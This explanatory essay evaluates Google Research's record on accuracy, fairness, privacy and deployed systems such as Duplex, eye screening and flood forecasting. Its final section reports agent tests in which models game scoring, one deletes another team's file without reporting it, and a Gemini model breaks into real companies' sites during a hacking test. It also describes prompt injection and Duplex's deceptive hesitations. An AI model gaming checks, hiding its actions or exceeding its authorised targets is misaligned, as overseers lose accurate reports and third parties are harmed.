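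The 11 per cent is a share of claims, so it can't be compared directly with Oumi's 56 per cent, which is a share of answers. An answer usually contains several claims. If each claim independently has an 11 per cent chance of lacking support, an answer with five claims will contain at least one unsupported claim about 44 per cent of the time.

On this evidence, people can be fairly confident that AI Overviews will get a simple factual question right. They have much less reason to be confident that the links will support the answer, which is what "grounded" would normally mean. This is a weakness, because a careful reader would use the links to catch the remaining errors. Google warns under its AI answers that they may include mistakes, which fits poorly with Matias's assurance. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews (Bonk 2026, *German court holds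 Google liable for false AI Overview answers*).

### Fairness

A system that is accurate on average can still be unfair if it performs badly for a particular group. Google Research's most developed method for addressing this in medicine is HEAL (Health Equity Assessment of machine Learning performance). Matias described it in 2024 as a way to measure whether a health tool performs equitably, with the aim of reducing health gaps between people of different sexes, ethnicities and socioeconomic backgrounds.

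The usual fairness check tests whether a tool is equally accurate for everyone. HEAL also takes into account how healthy each group is to begin with. Suppose a tool for detecting a disease is 90 per cent accurate for two groups, but people in one of them die of the disease twice as often. The tool passes a test of equal accuracy, but it may not be good enough by HEAL's standard, because a tool meant to narrow the gap should work at least as well, and preferably better, for the group with worse health. To apply the method, researchers measure the tool's accuracy for each group and compare the results with the differences in the groups' health.

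This demanding standard suits medicine, where a tool is meant to improve health and not merely to treat everyone's data alike. But the standard is relative, so a tool could do best for the group in the worst health and still be too inaccurate for anyone to use. Developers therefore also need a minimum level of accuracy for every group. The result also depends on which groups developers compare. A tool may look fair by sex and by ethnicity and still fail older women from one ethnic group, and measurements are less certain for smaller groups.

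Much of the other fairness work concerns data. In genetics, Google Research released new versions of DeepVariant, its software for finding variants in a person's DNA, which can cut errors by 30 per cent on genomes of diverse ancestries. That is a large improvement, but a patient cannot tell from a single average how well the software works for people of their own ancestry.

Matias's teams built datasets of offensive terms and social stereotypes from different cultures, which developers can use to check whether a language model repeats them. In 2025 they launched a platform where communities contribute data on under-represented languages and places. They also published ECLeKTic, a dataset that tests how well a model can answer questions in one language using information it learned in another. This matters for fairness as well as accuracy, because a model that gives a fact correctly in English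 but not in another language serves speakers of that language worse.

### Privacy

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, some of it personal, and can memorise passages and repeat them. Deleting names before training helps only a little, because other details can still identify someone. Google Research has put much of its effort into differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the finished model.

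To see how it works, imagine training a model twice, once with a particular record in the data and once without it. Training involves chance, so each dataset could lead to many different models. Differential privacy requires the two sets of possibilities to be nearly the same. Formally, for a training method M, any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results:

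Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. If ε is 0.1, including the record can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely. If ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7, and if ε is 8, it is nearly 3,000, which on its own is a very weak guarantee. The number δ (delta) is an allowance for cases in which the limit fails, and it should be tiny. When both numbers are small, someone who studies the finished model can learn little about whether the record was in the data, regardless of their skill or what else they know.

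Developers usually achieve this by changing how the model learns. At each step of training, they cap the influence of every example and then add random noise to the combined update. The noise hides the contribution of any one example, but the model can still learn patterns that thousands of examples share. The noise also makes the model less capable, because it hides some useful information, especially rare facts that appear in only a few places. Developers can recover some of the lost capability by averaging over many more examples at each step, but this takes more computing power.

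In 2025 Google Research used the method to train VaultGemma, one of Google's openly available Gemma models. Matias calls it the largest and most capable open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Training from scratch matters because protection that developers add only in a later round of training does not cover the text the model learned from at the start.

His description compares VaultGemma only with other private models. A comparison with an ordinary model of similar size would be needed to show how much capability is lost to privacy. The strength of the protection depends on ε and δ, and on what counts as one record. If a record is a stretch of text, and someone's phone number appears in fifty such stretches, the guarantee for that person is far weaker than the guarantee for any single stretch.

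Matias says that this work offers "much stronger protections to businesses and users". For now, those protections apply only to the systems that use it, and he does not claim that Google trained Gemini in the same way. Two widely used products, Google's Gboard keyboard and Google Maps, use other methods from his teams called federated learning and analytics, in which phones do part of the computation and send back summaries instead of raw data.

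The mathematical guarantee holds only if the software carries out the method correctly, and a programming error can remove the protection without any visible sign. Google Research has published methods for auditing such software and released much of its own code, including Jax Privacy, the library behind VaultGemma. Outsiders can therefore check the code for mistakes, but they still have to trust that Google's products run the same code with sensible settings.

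## How has the approach held up when systems were put to use?

Developers choose the conditions of a benchmark, but they have much less control over conditions in a busy clinic or on a phone call to a restaurant. Google Duplex, the eye-screening system and the flood forecasts came from Matias's teams or from groups now in Google Research. The Gemini agents came from Google DeepMind.

### Google Duplex

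On 8 May 2018, Leviathan and Matias announced in *Google Duplex* (2018) a system that could telephone a business and carry out a simple task such as booking a table. Pichai played recordings of two calls at Google's developer conference that day. The staff who answered evidently did not realise that they were talking to software, according to Inquirer's *Human-sounding Google Assistant sparks ethics questions* (2018). The voice said "um" and "uh", which Leviathan and Matias explained as sounds people make while they gather their thoughts. The sounds also covered the pauses while the software worked out its reply.

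The audience cheered, but many people who heard the recordings afterwards were appalled. Fortune (2018) reported that the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci described the calls as "horrifying" because the assistant pretended to be human, did not disclose that it was a bot and added hesitations that deceived the listener. Other critics called the hesitations "deception by design", according to Speech Technology's *Google’s Duplex Lets a Bot Be Your Voice*. The hesitations' practical use in filling pauses only partly justifies them, because "One moment, please" would also fill a pause without suggesting that a person was thinking.

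Privacy International's *Google's AI voice calling assistant raises controversy* added a legal objection. Google's servers had to process what the person said, which could break the law in places where both parties must consent to a recording. It was also unclear how that person could find out how long Google kept the data.

Google demonstrated Duplex before settling how the software would disclose that it was an AI. Leviathan and Matias wrote that transparency was important and that they would experiment to find the right approach. Matias then told the technology site CNET that the software would "likely" tell people they were talking to an AI, while Google's representatives did not answer the same question, according to the NZ Herald. Two days after the demonstration, Bloomberg's *Google grapples with 'horrifying' reaction to Duplex AI experiment* (2018) reported that the product was unfinished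 and that Google had not agreed on how to handle disclosure. The same day, Google said it was "designing this feature with disclosure built-in" and called the recordings an early demo.

Google kept the promise when it let reporters try Duplex that June. The calls began with a statement that the caller was automated and was recording. This answered Tufekci's main complaint but only part of the complaint about consent, because a restaurant that wanted the booking had little choice but to accept the recording.

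A different gap between the demonstration and the product came out a year later, in May 2019, when Google told the New York Times that people started about a quarter of Duplex calls and stepped in during about 15 per cent of the rest. That put people on roughly 36 per cent of the calls. The Takeout joked about this in *Google's Human-Sounding, Reservation-Making Robots Are Sometimes Just Humans*. Using people as a backup is sensible, but the need for them meant that Duplex was less capable than the recordings had led many listeners to think.

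Duplex was the easiest of the four cases to fix, because it needed only one sentence at the start of each call. Google could have included that sentence in the demonstration without first learning anything from users, since anyone who asked how the receptionist would feel could have seen the problem.

### Diabetic eye screening

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness if doctors do not catch it in time. Screening means photographing the retina and having a specialist look for signs of damage. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and about 200 retina specialists, so patients could wait up to ten weeks for a result. Google hoped software could read the photograph while the patient was still in the clinic.

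The case for trying it rested on a 2016 study by Gulshan and colleagues in the medical journal JAMA. They trained a neural network on about 128,000 retinal photographs that ophthalmologists had graded, then tested it on two other collections. At a setting meant to miss as few cases as possible, it caught 97.5 per cent of the eyes that needed referral in the larger collection (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 93.4 per cent of the healthy eyes (its specificity). The results on the smaller collection were similar.

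These figures covered only photographs that were good enough to grade, which in the larger collection meant about 8,800 of nearly 10,000. Leaving out the rest is reasonable in a study of whether software can recognise disease, because nobody can tell the correct grade for an unreadable photograph. But a clinic can't leave them out, because those patients still need an answer.

Beede and colleagues (2020), a team at Google, studied nurses' use of the system in 11 Thai clinics. In the first six months the nurses put 1,838 images through it, and it rejected 393, or 21 per cent, as too poor to grade. Only two clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. In a bright room the pupil shrinks and lets less light reach the retina, so many photographs came out blurred or partly dark. The system rejected such images even when it could have made a strong prediction from them.

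Rejecting doubtful photographs protects patients from a false all-clear. In Thailand, though, the protocol required nurses to refer anyone with an ungradable image to a specialist at another site. A patient without a car could lose a day's work making a long trip that might prove unnecessary, so some nurses discouraged patients from taking part. Slow internet connections were also a problem because each photograph had to be sent to a remote server, and at one clinic the connection failed for two hours.

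The JAMA results could still be right, because Gulshan and colleagues measured whether the software could read good photographs, while Beede and colleagues found that clinics could not reliably take them. Accuracy on gradable images is not enough to predict how many patients will leave with a useful result.

After the fieldwork, Google changed the procedure so that eye specialists would review the rejected photographs together with the patient's records before deciding whether the patient had to travel. The researchers also held design workshops with nurses and specialists at future sites. The change reduced needless referrals, but it gave some of the work back to the specialists, whose shortage had prompted the project.

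Google deserves credit for reporting its own product's failures in detail, and the study is a good example of Matias's "magic cycle". But a few visits before the installation would probably have revealed the clinics' bright rooms and slow connections.

Later results were much better. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022, The Lancet Digital Health) followed more than 7,600 patients at nine Thai primary care sites, with retina specialists checking the system's readings. The system caught 91.4 per cent of vision-threatening cases, compared with 84.8 per cent for the specialists, and both correctly cleared about 95 per cent of the other patients. The 91.4 per cent sensitivity is lower than the 97.5 per cent reported in JAMA, but the two studies counted different grades of disease, so the difference is not evidence of a decline.

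Brant and colleagues (2025), in JAMA Network Open, checked a sample of about 4,500 of the roughly 600,000 patients the system had screened at 45 sites in India. The system detected 97 per cent of severe cases and cleared about 96 per cent of patients without severe disease. This is stronger evidence than a trial because it comes from several years of routine use, during which cameras age and staff change.

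Google's total in October 2024 was also about 600,000 screenings. Its partners in India and Thailand had just agreed to provide 6 million more over ten years, which would average 600,000 a year, so the total is probably much higher by now.

The number of screenings doesn't show how many people kept their sight, because a patient with a positive result still has to reach a specialist, receive treatment and return for more, and each step depends on money, transport and staff. The studies in Thailand and India show that the software can find the disease under ordinary conditions. They measured accuracy and did not report how many patients avoided blindness.

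### Flood forecasting

Matias often uses flood forecasting as an example of AI's benefits. A few days' notice lets people move themselves, their animals and their belongings. Google began with a pilot around the Indian city of Patna in 2018. Its larger promise was to forecast floods on rivers without gauges to measure the water. Most of the world's rivers have none, and hydrologists normally need years of gauge records to adjust a model to a particular river.

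Nearing and colleagues (2024), in Nature, tested whether a neural network could work without those records. They trained it on weather, terrain and river flow from 5,680 gauges, but held some gauges back and had the model predict the flow there without their data. They compared its predictions with those of GloFAS, the global flood system of the European Union's Copernicus programme.

The study scored each system on floods of different rarity. A "five-year" flood is a flow that a river reaches on average once in five years. Precision is the share of predicted floods that happened, and recall is the share of actual floods that the system predicted. The F1 score combines the two:

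F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a system predicts ten floods and five occur, its precision is 0.5. If the river flooded 20 times, its recall is 0.25 and its F1 score is 0.33. A system can't score well on F1 by predicting floods constantly, which would give high recall but poor precision, or by predicting only the most obvious flood.

On this measure, the AI model's forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's same-day estimates, or more so. The model also predicted five-year floods about as well as GloFAS predicted one-year floods, which are easier to predict. This is a large gain, particularly for Africa and other regions with few gauges. However, a model can be well ahead of the previous best and still miss many floods. The study also measured river flow, not the depth of water in a particular street.

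Google's forecasts covered 80 countries when the paper appeared. That November, Google introduced a better model, which it said was as accurate seven days ahead as the old one had been at five, and extended coverage to 100 countries and 700 million people. By the end of 2025, Matias was reporting coverage of 150 countries and more than two billion people for the most significant river floods. Part of the growth came from "virtual gauges", points where the model makes forecasts although the river has no instrument. Forecasts could help most in these places, but they are also hardest to check there.

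A person is "covered" if a forecast exists for where they live. The forecast can help only if they receive it, believe it, and have somewhere to go and a way to get there.

There is reasonable evidence that warnings were sent. Nevo and colleagues (2022), in Hydrology and Earth System Sciences, reported that Google's system sent more than 100 million alerts in India and Bangladesh during the 2021 monsoon. This is a count of messages, and one phone can receive several. It also leaves out people without a smartphone, who are often poorer and more exposed to floods.

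In the Indian state of Bihar, Google worked with the nonprofit Yuganter, which recruited local volunteers to pass flood alerts on to their neighbours. Economists at Yale studied the results and found that households in villages with volunteers were more likely to get a warning before the water arrived. Because the researchers asked the households themselves, this is better evidence of whether warnings reach people than the number of alerts sent. It also suggests that phone notifications alone had been missing many households.

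The evidence that warnings reduce harm is mostly indirect. Nearing and colleagues cite an estimate that raising warning systems in developing countries to the standard of those in rich countries would save about 23,000 lives a year, but it covers warning systems in general. Pople and colleagues (2021) came closer to measuring an effect. In July 2020 the World Food Programme sent about $53 each to thousands of households in Bangladesh when forecasts showed that a severe flood was coming. Households that received the money were 36 per cent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood.

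The programme in Bangladesh did not use Google's model, so it is evidence for acting on forecasts in general, not on Google's in particular. It also combined the forecast with cash, and the cash may account for most of the benefit. A similar study that compared areas with and without Google's alerts, and counted deaths, injuries and lost property, would be much better evidence of the benefit than another increase in the number of countries covered.

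### AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, for example by editing files and running programs. Google DeepMind builds Gemini, so the record of Gemini agents bears on the company's "bold and responsible" slogan, not on the work of Matias's teams. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. In *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) promised "frontier-level intelligence" for complex coding and analysis at a lower cost.

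Two weeks later the security company Gray Swan published results from its own safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which include a test of reward hacking, or satisfying the measure of success without properly doing the job. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repetitions of each variant. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was using and did not report it.

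| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash did worst of the 20 models, behind even the weakest open ones, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 per cent, with a range from 1.2 to 7.8, so the gap between Neon and the Claude models could be partly chance, though chance can't explain the gap between 62.8 and 0.8.

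The scenarios were also built to offer a chance to cheat, so the figures do not mean that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats on most everyday tasks. Gray Swan has a commercial interest in the field because it sells private evaluations to AI developers. However, it says it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

Google's newer models did better, with the Gemini 4 family scoring between 8.0 and 19.5 per cent. This may be because Google trained them specifically against cheating or because they are more capable, and the scores are consistent with either explanation. Google also examines the problem itself, in a section of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on "specification gaming, cheating and overreach". TechCrunch asked Google for comment on Gray Swan's findings, but the version of TechCrunch's report published by InternetUA contains no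 reply.

Google did best on another of Gray Swan's tests, which measured resistance to prompt injection. This is an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, so that the agent obeys the attacker instead of the user. Across 15 different attacks, the success rate was 2.3 per cent against Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5 per cent against Gemini 4 Carbon and 94.3 per cent against the most vulnerable model, from Nvidia. Google's agents are therefore among the hardest for an outsider to turn against the user, but they are more likely than OpenAI's to cut corners when nobody is attacking them.

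In May 2026, the testing firm Irregular was assessing Gemini's hacking skills when the model broke into the websites of three real companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, told The Verge that the model had found information online and guessed credentials for sites it mistook for part of the exercise, and that it stopped in all three cases. "In this case, the model acted appropriately," she said. Google called the episode "mistaken identity", not misalignment, and did not disclose it until the Wall Street Journal approached the company in September. Sabin (2026) pointed out in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google was by then one of the few AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse.

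Adkins has a point about the model. An agent that attacks the wrong target by mistake and then stops is less worrying than one that knows the target is real and carries on. But the model stopped only after it had broken in, so the limits of the test had already failed. Google's reason for staying silent is weaker, because the cause of a break-in, whether misalignment or a mix-up, doesn't affect whether other people need to know about it. Other developers who run similar tests could have used a warning in May.
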